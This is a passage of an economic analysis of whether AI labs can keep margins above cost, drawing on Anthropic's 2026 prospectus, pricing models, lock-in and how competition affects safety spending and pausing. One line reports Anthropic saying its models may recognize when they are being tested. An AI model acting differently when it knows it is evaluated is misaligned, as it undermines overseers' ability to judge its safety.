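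Which of them is right depends on where the margin comes from. Suppose a leading lab sells 10 billion tasks a year at $3 each, that each task costs $1 to run, and that the lab spends its whole $20 billion margin on training. If progress stops, it no longer needs to train new models and keeps the $20 billion a year as profit until its rivals catch up. If the systems then become identical and the sellers have plenty of spare computing power, the price falls to $1 and the profit to zero. If there are three sellers with limited computing power instead, the price is $1.29, and the lab's profit on the same 10 billion tasks is $2.9 billion. But if each system still suits different buyers, the price can stay at $3.

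Patel's objection therefore applies strongly to labs whose only advantage is a better model, since from 2024 to 2026 rivals took between a few weeks and most of a year to match a better model. A horizontal difference could last longer, because a rival gains less from copying a system that another lab's customers already use.

The Cournot margin is harder to judge. Much of the cost of entering the industry is training a model as good as the leaders', and that cost should fall if the leaders' models stop improving. Once an open-weight model was good enough, anyone with computing power could enter, so the number of sellers would depend on how many companies had it. Owners of data centres might then earn the margin, even if they had never trained a model.

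### The argument that labs are in a commodity trap

Unlike Amodei, Narayanan and Kapur expect in *Up the Stack* (2026) that competition will push the price of using a model towards its marginal cost, so customers will keep most of the enormous value AI creates. In their account, labs for now have to spend more than their entire revenue on training to stay at the frontier. When that spending slows, they expect the industry to move closer to Bertrand's model.

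They argue that selling access to a model meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models that perform similarly, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks.
- The labs have similar costs, because new methods spread quickly.
- Any lab can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly.
- Labs can change their prices freely, and competition from slightly weaker models makes it hard for them to collude.
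- Customers can switch cheaply, because software can send the same request to any provider.

Most of these conditions seem to hold for developers who buy tokens. The most doubtful is that models are alike, since buyers have preferred different labs' models for different tasks. The difference needn't be large to matter. In Hotelling's model, a misfit cost of 50 cents on a task that costs the lab $1 gives a price of $1.50, a margin of 33%. Narayanan and Kapur point out that cheaper open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of uses. For those, the misfit cost may be close to zero.

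They also treat the shortage of computing power as temporary. More chips and more efficient software would end a shortage caused by demand outgrowing chip production. But in Kreps and Scheinkman's model, sellers choose to limit their capacity because adding more would lower their prices, and they would do so even if chips were plentiful.

Amodei, however, gave a different reason for limiting capacity. He told Patel that Anthropic had not bought enough computing to serve revenue that kept growing tenfold a year, because a lab that did could go bankrupt if demand came a year late. That caution would matter less once demand was easier to predict. Labs also buy computing for research, and a lab that later needs less for training than it booked can use the rest to serve customers. An industry that builds for research could therefore end up with far more capacity than Cournot's model predicts.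 This is a good reason to expect prices below $1.29 in a slowdown, and perhaps below $1.

### What six older industries suggest

Narayanan and Kapur support their forecast with the history of six industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, they found that the companies that built the infrastructure captured little of its value. Competition or regulation reduced their margins, and many failed.

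Telecommunications companies overbuilt in the late 1990s, increasing the capacity of their networks 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared, while businesses that used the cheap capacity prospered. American railways did well for longer. Their capital earned an estimated 15% a year in direct and indirect returns up to 1860, but then capacity caught up with demand and many of them went bankrupt. Airlines still typically have net margins of only 2–4%.

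Cloud computing and chip manufacturing partly protected their margins. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, through special services, fees for moving data out and contracts with minimum spending commitments. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure business keeps its margins only if it dominates its market or becomes more like software, where gross margins of 75% or more have lasted for decades. They expect labs to become more like software companies by selling products and services built on their models.

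Amodei thinks cloud companies are profitable because there are only three or four of them, and that AI labs will be profitable for the same reason. But if cloud profits come instead from how hard it is for customers to leave, having only a few labs wouldn't be enough, since a developer can switch models much more easily than a company can move its databases.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are only six cases and the two exceptions are the ones most closely related to AI. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar argues that regulation, rather than the economics of infrastructure, kept railways, electricity and telecommunications companies from capturing more of the value they created. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge the dispute and give it as a reason to rely on economic theory as well as history. Their argument therefore depends more on their claims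 that models are alike and that computing will be plentiful.

They also calculate whether labs could make up for thin margins by selling more. They start from estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and suppose the industry has to earn this back in five years with a net margin of 5%. The revenue it would need each year is

$4 trillion / (5 × 0.05) = $16 trillion

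for the lower estimate and $32 trillion for the higher, which is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

The calculation exaggerates the problem if "net margin" has its usual meaning. Companies subtract each year's share of their equipment costs to get net profit, so a company with any net profit has already earned that share back. The calculation therefore counts the investment twice unless the 5% is a margin over running costs alone. A margin that low might occur in a price war between companies with idle data centres, but airlines' 2–4% is not a margin over running costs alone. With a 22% margin over running costs, the industry would need $3.6 trillion to $7.2 trillion a year, and with Amodei's 67%, it would need $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion. The required revenue depends heavily on the margin, which is what is in dispute.

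### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it a week later. It discloses in detail the finances of a company that earns nearly all its money from AI models and tools.

The prospectus gives some support to both sides. Its warning that differentiation among models "may narrow" describes the main condition for Bertrand competition. Anthropic also warns that customers could cut their spending or move to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Neither warning shows how likely Anthropic thinks this is. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic also reports that each new version of Claude has increased sales. That fits Patel's view that a lab's margin depends on continuing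 progress.

The quarterly results come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and, for the first quarter, from subtracting the second from the half-year totals in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026):

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −35% |
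| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | +8% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

The operating results exclude a much larger accounting loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, mostly because the rise in its own value increased the value of notes that investors could convert into its shares. That loss does not show whether selling AI is profitable.

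An operating margin near zero can't settle the dispute either, because it could mean that a lab's prices barely cover its costs, as a commodity seller's would, or that the lab is spending its margin on the next model, as Amodei describes. A better test is to compare revenue with the cost of computing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure, for both training and serving customers, at $10 billion, or about 59% of revenue. Even if all of that spending had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have had about 41% of its revenue left. If half of it did, as in Amodei's illustration, about 71% was left.

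So Anthropic's prices in 2026 were well above the marginal cost of computing. Narayanan and Kapur can reply that their prediction is about a mature industry. Anthropic's accounts can't disprove that prediction, but they show that competition among several capable labs and a growing supply of open-weight models hadn't yet forced prices down to cost.

The trend in costs also fits Amodei's model fairly well. Spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. He had told Patel that labs could become profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and Anthropic had its first operating profit in the second quarter.

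The third quarter fits Amodei's illustration less well. Demand exceeded the computing power Anthropic had booked, which in the illustration should have made the company more profitable. Instead, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts, and named this as a main cause of its operating loss. The illustration assumes that a lab can't get more computing power once it has placed its order. If it can, some of the profit from unexpected demand goes to whoever supplies the extra capacity.

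Another part of the loss came from a $2 billion charge that quarter for a programme that matches donations, which was unrelated to competition. Without the charge, Anthropic's operating margin would have been about 8%. An adjusted margin that Anthropic also publishes still fell, from about 19% to about 15%.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, to 47%. thezvi attributes this partly to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's for a period, which would be evidence for vertical differentiation. But a company with no spare computing capacity can't grow as fast as demand, so the slowdown isn't clear evidence that customers were leaving. Anthropic's price cut for Claude Opus in September was unusual for a seller short of capacity, unless it had found a cheaper way to run the model or was worried about its rivals.

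### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Reports of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing ranged from $417 billion to about $800 billion in October, and the amended prospectus gave a still higher total. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that the October filing left its table of contractual obligations completely blank. Journalists therefore had to add up individual deals, and they drew the line in different places:

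| Source of the count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, in TechCentral.ie | At least $417 billion | Commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, without cancellable or planned contracts |
| *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi | About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel |
| *New York Times*, in The Indian Express | Up to $807 billion | Computing, chips and data centres, including conditional deals |
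| Amended prospectus, November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives another figure, more than $500 billion, which counts deals with six partners. The amended filing mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely spending, mostly on Google's chips, that is not in its total because those agreements have no fixed dollar amounts.

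The best figure for Anthropic's signed commitments with a stated price is $895.4 billion, but the completed table of obligations includes only about $320 billion of that. The rest is probably mostly leases that haven't started yet. Over the shorter term, the amounts due by date are more useful than the totals. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

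At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the first 12 months. After that, the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic spent 59% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter. To keep these payments to that share, it would need average revenue of nearly $200 billion a year, about three times its current pace. Anthropic had just grown 47% in three months, so it could reach that level quickly, but doing so would be much harder if prices fell faster than use grew.

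These contracts put Anthropic in the position of the labs in the Kreps and Scheinkman example. It has to pay many of its suppliers, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses their computers. If demand keeps up, those computers will be busy and Anthropic will have little reason to undercut anyone. In a slump, Anthropic and every other lab with similar contracts would be better off selling answers at any price above the small cost they could avoid by not producing them. Fixed commitments therefore make both forecasts more extreme, with decent margins in a shortage and losses in a glut.

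Anthropic has some protection against a bad year or two. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale brought in about $79 billion more. Together these would cover the commitments due over the next two years, though not its other costs.

### What investors paid

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic set the offer price at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and the shares opened at $111.50 before losing some of that gain, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market listing. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive, and about $2 trillion at the opening price.

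A value of $1.5 trillion is hard to reconcile with a commodity business. Suppose investors pay 25 times a company's yearly profit. They would then need to expect Anthropic to eventually earn about $60 billion a year. If it keeps a third of its revenue as profit, as in Amodei's illustration, it needs $180 billion of revenue, less than three times its third-quarter pace. With an airline's margin of 2–4%, it needs $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion of revenue. Investors who bought at $83 were in effect betting that Anthropic would avoid commodity margins through better models or the products it builds on them.

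Their bet is weak evidence that it will. Investors in telecommunications were just as confident in the late 1990s. Analysts also disagreed about Anthropic's shares, with estimates ranging from a fair value of $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a separate sale, but they had another reason to invest. They all supply chips or computing power that labs depend on, so they can profit from Anthropic's spending even if Anthropic never profits from its models.

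## How labs respond, and what that does to competition and safety

A lab whose model is no better than its rivals' can still charge more than its costs if it sells something customers find harder to replace than a model. Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to avoid commodity pricing this way, because they think one lab is unlikely to dominate the market.

### Products built on the model

Developers who buy tokens can switch labs easily, but switching is harder for people who use a finished product because their files and habits are tied to it and their colleagues use it too. According to Narayanan and Kapur, ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its API in early 2026, but Claude Code was growing very fast. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic describing individual users as a "powerful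 top-of-funnel engine". People try Claude on their own and recommend it at work, and eventually the whole organization uses it.

Labs that sell products have to compete with companies that already have the customers. Microsoft bundles its Copilot assistant with its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini, so the AI seems to cost the customer nothing extra. Some of these rivals also buy from the labs. The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic's products took too many of Microsoft's users, Microsoft would have a reason to buy its AI elsewhere.

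Labs could also charge for results, for example by collecting a fee for each customer complaint their system resolves. If settling a claim saves an insurer $10, a lab might ask for $4 instead of billing $1 for tokens. But a rival with an identical system could undercut that fee, so charging for results only helps a lab whose customers are already hard to win away. Results are also hard to define. Narayanan and Kapur point out that customers could put several problems into one complaint, and that labs could close complaints without solving anything.

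### Agents that learn a customer's business

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first major release that works like a "digital worker" rather than a tool. Such an agent works alongside every team in a company and picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. They warn that the company effectively can't replace the agent unless it can take that knowledge to another supplier.

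Suppose an insurer has a million claims a year, and a rival lab offers an identical system for $1 per claim. Switching would cost the insurer $500,000 in retraining and lost knowledge. If the insurer plans two years ahead, its current lab can charge up to $1.25 per claim before switching would save money. If the current lab's system learns so much that switching would cost $2 million, the limit rises to $2.

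Labs don't keep all of that extra money as profit, because a lab that expects to earn $500,000 from a customer later has a reason to offer discounts of up to that amount to win the customer. An insurer that foresees the higher price can therefore demand an upfront discount worth most of the extra money. Lock-in does more harm to customers who don't foresee it and to labs that enter the market after most customers have signed up elsewhere.

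Narayanan and Kapur describe several other kinds of lock-in:

- Long contracts and minimum spending commitments make it expensive to leave, although experienced buyers will insist on being able to move.
- Employees get better at working with one lab's agents and worse at doing the work unaided.
- Buyers often can't judge the quality of advice or writing even afterwards, so they stay with a supplier they trust.
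- A lab that trains on its customers' data could improve its product with each new customer. Most firms have refused to allow this, but one well-paid customer in each industry might be enough to start the process.

Most of this is still a forecast. OpenAI's marketplace for customized chatbots failed to create a network effect, and established software companies such as Salesforce and SAP store much of the data that agents need.

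Human-level AI could also make it easier for customers to switch labs. In a November 2025 interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said labs were training models to move companies' data and programs off old systems. An AI system as capable as a good employee could presumably also learn the job by reading its predecessor's notes and questioning the staff. Lock-in would then depend less on the work of switching and more on whether the customer had a right to the notes.

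### Whether the value is in the model or around it

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted in that interview (Patel's *Satya Nadella*) that the labs would capture most of the value. He said a lab may suffer a "winner's curse", in which it does all the hard work but its model is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. He thought there would always be a fairly capable open-weight model, which a company with its own data and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and information) could train for its own purposes. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already had a setting that chose among models automatically.

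Dylan Patel replied that Anthropic's gross margin on answering requests had risen from well below 40% to over 60% during 2025, despite more competition from other labs and Chinese open-weight models. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, argued that scaffolding makes up for models' weaknesses, so it should matter less as the models improve. He said a human-level system could use any software a person can, with no special connection to Microsoft's. Nadella answered that even fully autonomous agents would need storage, security and identity systems, which Microsoft sells.

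The market for coding agents only partly supports Nadella. Dylan Patel estimated that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot went from nearly all of that market to less than a quarter in a year. Microsoft owned a leading code editor and the site where many programmers store their work, but this didn't keep customers from choosing other products. Cursor, however, had about as much revenue as Claude Code while relying heavily on other companies' models, so a company could succeed without a leading model of its own.

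Nadella allowed one exception, for a single model that was used almost everywhere and learned continually from the work it did. That, he said, would be "game, set, match". He didn't expect it to happen, because different models were succeeding in different fields and countries. Microsoft stood to benefit if no single model dominated, since it sold the surrounding software and computing and had access to OpenAI's models for another seven years.

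### Limiting who gets the best systems

A lab can stop rivals from distilling its best system by using it only for its own research or businesses. Nathan Lambert predicts that leading labs will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products, according to Narayanan and Kapur. Anthropic uses Claude for a growing share of its programming and research, but it also sells Claude. Keeping new models private would be expensive for Anthropic, since most of its recent revenue came from models less than six months old.

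Labs more often limit who can use certain abilities. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

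Limits of this kind could also let a lab charge different prices for the same model. Suppose 1,000 security teams would each pay $50 for a search of their code, 100,000 other customers would each pay $3 for an ordinary task, and either job costs the lab $1:

| What the lab offers | Earned from security teams | Earned from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version at $3 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $202,000 |
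| One version at $50 | $49,000 | $0 | $49,000 |
| Restricted version at $50, ordinary version at $3 | $49,000 | $200,000 | $249,000 |

The security teams can't save money by buying the ordinary version, because its safeguards block work they need to do. The checks that keep criminals away from the restricted version therefore also let the lab charge the higher price.

This advantage lasts only until rivals offer the same ability. Anthropic said in June that many other companies might have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. Until then, a lab has both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access. Once security teams can buy the same ability elsewhere without any checks, a lab that keeps its restrictions loses sales. Its choice to keep or drop them then will be better evidence of its motives than its decision to introduce them.

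### What lock-in would do to competition

Narayanan and Kapur expect mainly financial damage if labs fail to escape the commodity trap, as investors lose confidence in a huge building programme. They worry more about labs escaping it by locking in their customers. Every business that depends on AI would then pay more, and newcomers would find it very hard to challenge the few companies in control.

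They recommend acting before customers are locked in, with standards that let different companies' systems work together, rules that let customers move their data, and clear information about the cost of switching. They say American and British competition authorities have so far concentrated on the lower layers of the industry, such as chips and models. These remedies would make switching easier and so push labs back towards price competition.

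Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar sees alliances between labs and cloud companies, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, as the main source of lock-in. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that Google and Amazon are at once Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Even if models became commodities, companies like these could gain power from owning the computers and the customer relationships.

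### Less money for safety

Thin margins would leave labs less to spend on making their systems safe. Suppose a lab sells 10 billion tasks a year that cost $1 each to run, and spends 5% of its margin on safety. At a price of $3, it would spend $1 billion a year on safety. At $1.29, the price three equal labs would charge in the earlier Cournot example, it would spend $145 million. At $1, it would have only investors' money to spend.

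But good margins don't guarantee much spending on safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic was charging well above its computing costs at the time. The figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, and we can't tell how much margins matter without similar figures from labs with thinner margins. Anthropic also says the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

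Labs spend little on safety partly because they share the benefits. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. If a $100 million research project would reduce the expected cost of such incidents by $240 million, shared equally among three labs, each lab would save $80 million. None would therefore pay for the project alone, although together they would gain $140 million.

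Interchangeable models would make labs more careful about incidents that customers can trace to one lab, because those customers could switch to another lab at once. But interchangeable models could also make labs less careful about very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has, and a lab that expects little future profit has less to lose. Insurance may not cover the losses a lab can't pay. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic says the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

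### The cost of pausing

A lab without a lead has more to lose by pausing. Suppose a task costs $1 to run, and every six months of progress makes the best systems worth $2 more per task. If a lab that is six months ahead pauses for six months, it loses its advantage but ends up level with its rivals. If a lab that started level pauses for six months, its system ends up worth $2 less per task than its rivals', so it has to charge $2 less to compete. If its rivals already charge only $1, it can't, and it loses all its customers.

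Anthropic's policy changed in a way that fits this reasoning. In 2023 it pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that the pledge gave it a commercial reason to finish safeguards on time, since it would lose customers if a model were delayed. The pledge had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

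On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists the replacements as nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, he called the change a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that the world is no safer if one company stops while the others race ahead.

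Kaplan's argument is stronger if models are interchangeable, because a paused lab's customers could get the same work from a rival the next day, and the pause would hardly reduce the use of dangerous systems. However, the policy change isn't evidence that interchangeability caused the problem. Labs racing to build very different systems could face the same pressure, and Anthropic was also raising $30 billion from investors that month.

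Easy copying can also reduce what a lab loses by pausing. If rivals can match any advance within months, being first is worth less, and a lab that has paused can catch up by copying what the others have learned. But the lab still has to pay for the computers it has booked, and if AI-run research made leads grow quickly, it might never catch up. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that such research could produce models faster than the company could evaluate and safeguard them. AI-run research could therefore increase both the need for a pause and the pressure against one.

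Anthropic acknowledges that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints (Hürriyet Daily News). In a September essay, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. He has said that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay, which is consistent with wanting every lab to slow down but being reluctant to do so alone.

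On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection from investors, because the company must balance their interests against a public purpose and its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But if Anthropic paused, its customers could still leave for a lab that hadn't.

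### Whether buyers reward safety

If AI systems are equally capable, buyers may choose the safest or most reliable one. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic says in its prospectus that "the market will reward" safe and trustworthy AI, but this is a prediction rather than an observed result.

Buyers have good reason to care about some kinds of safety. An insurer suffers directly if an AI agent leaks its customers' records. It suffers much less if a stranger uses the same model to design a weapon, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that prevents such misuse. Competition should therefore reward reliability more than protection against catastrophes.

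Buyers also can't easily tell which model is safest. Anthropic says its models may recognize when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety. If a lab can't be sure how its own model will behave, an insurer choosing among three models has to rely largely on reputation.

At least one large buyer has punished a lab for its restrictions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Safeguards can therefore lose a lab customers as well as attract them, although a political conflict with a government is weak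 evidence of how ordinary firms would behave.

### Close rivals and concentrated power

Anthropic also warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, according to Nolan. Close rivals make it harder for one lab to gain such power, since customers and governments can switch to another lab if the first makes unacceptable demands. So far no leading lab's model has remained the best for long. Whether that continues depends largely on whether AI-run research lets one lab get far ahead of the others.

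Competition among labs also makes dangerous abilities more widely available. If only one lab has a system that can break into a power company's network, that lab's safeguards determine who can use that ability. If ten labs have equivalent systems, an attacker can use the one with the weakest safeguards. Once any lab has published its system's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

Interchangeable systems have one safety advantage for the firms that use them. An insurer that discovers a dangerous fault in its system can replace it quickly, whereas a firm that depends on a digital worker's unwritten knowledge may keep using that worker despite the fault. But switching won't remove the danger if rival labs' systems have the same fault, and today's models already share many mistakes.
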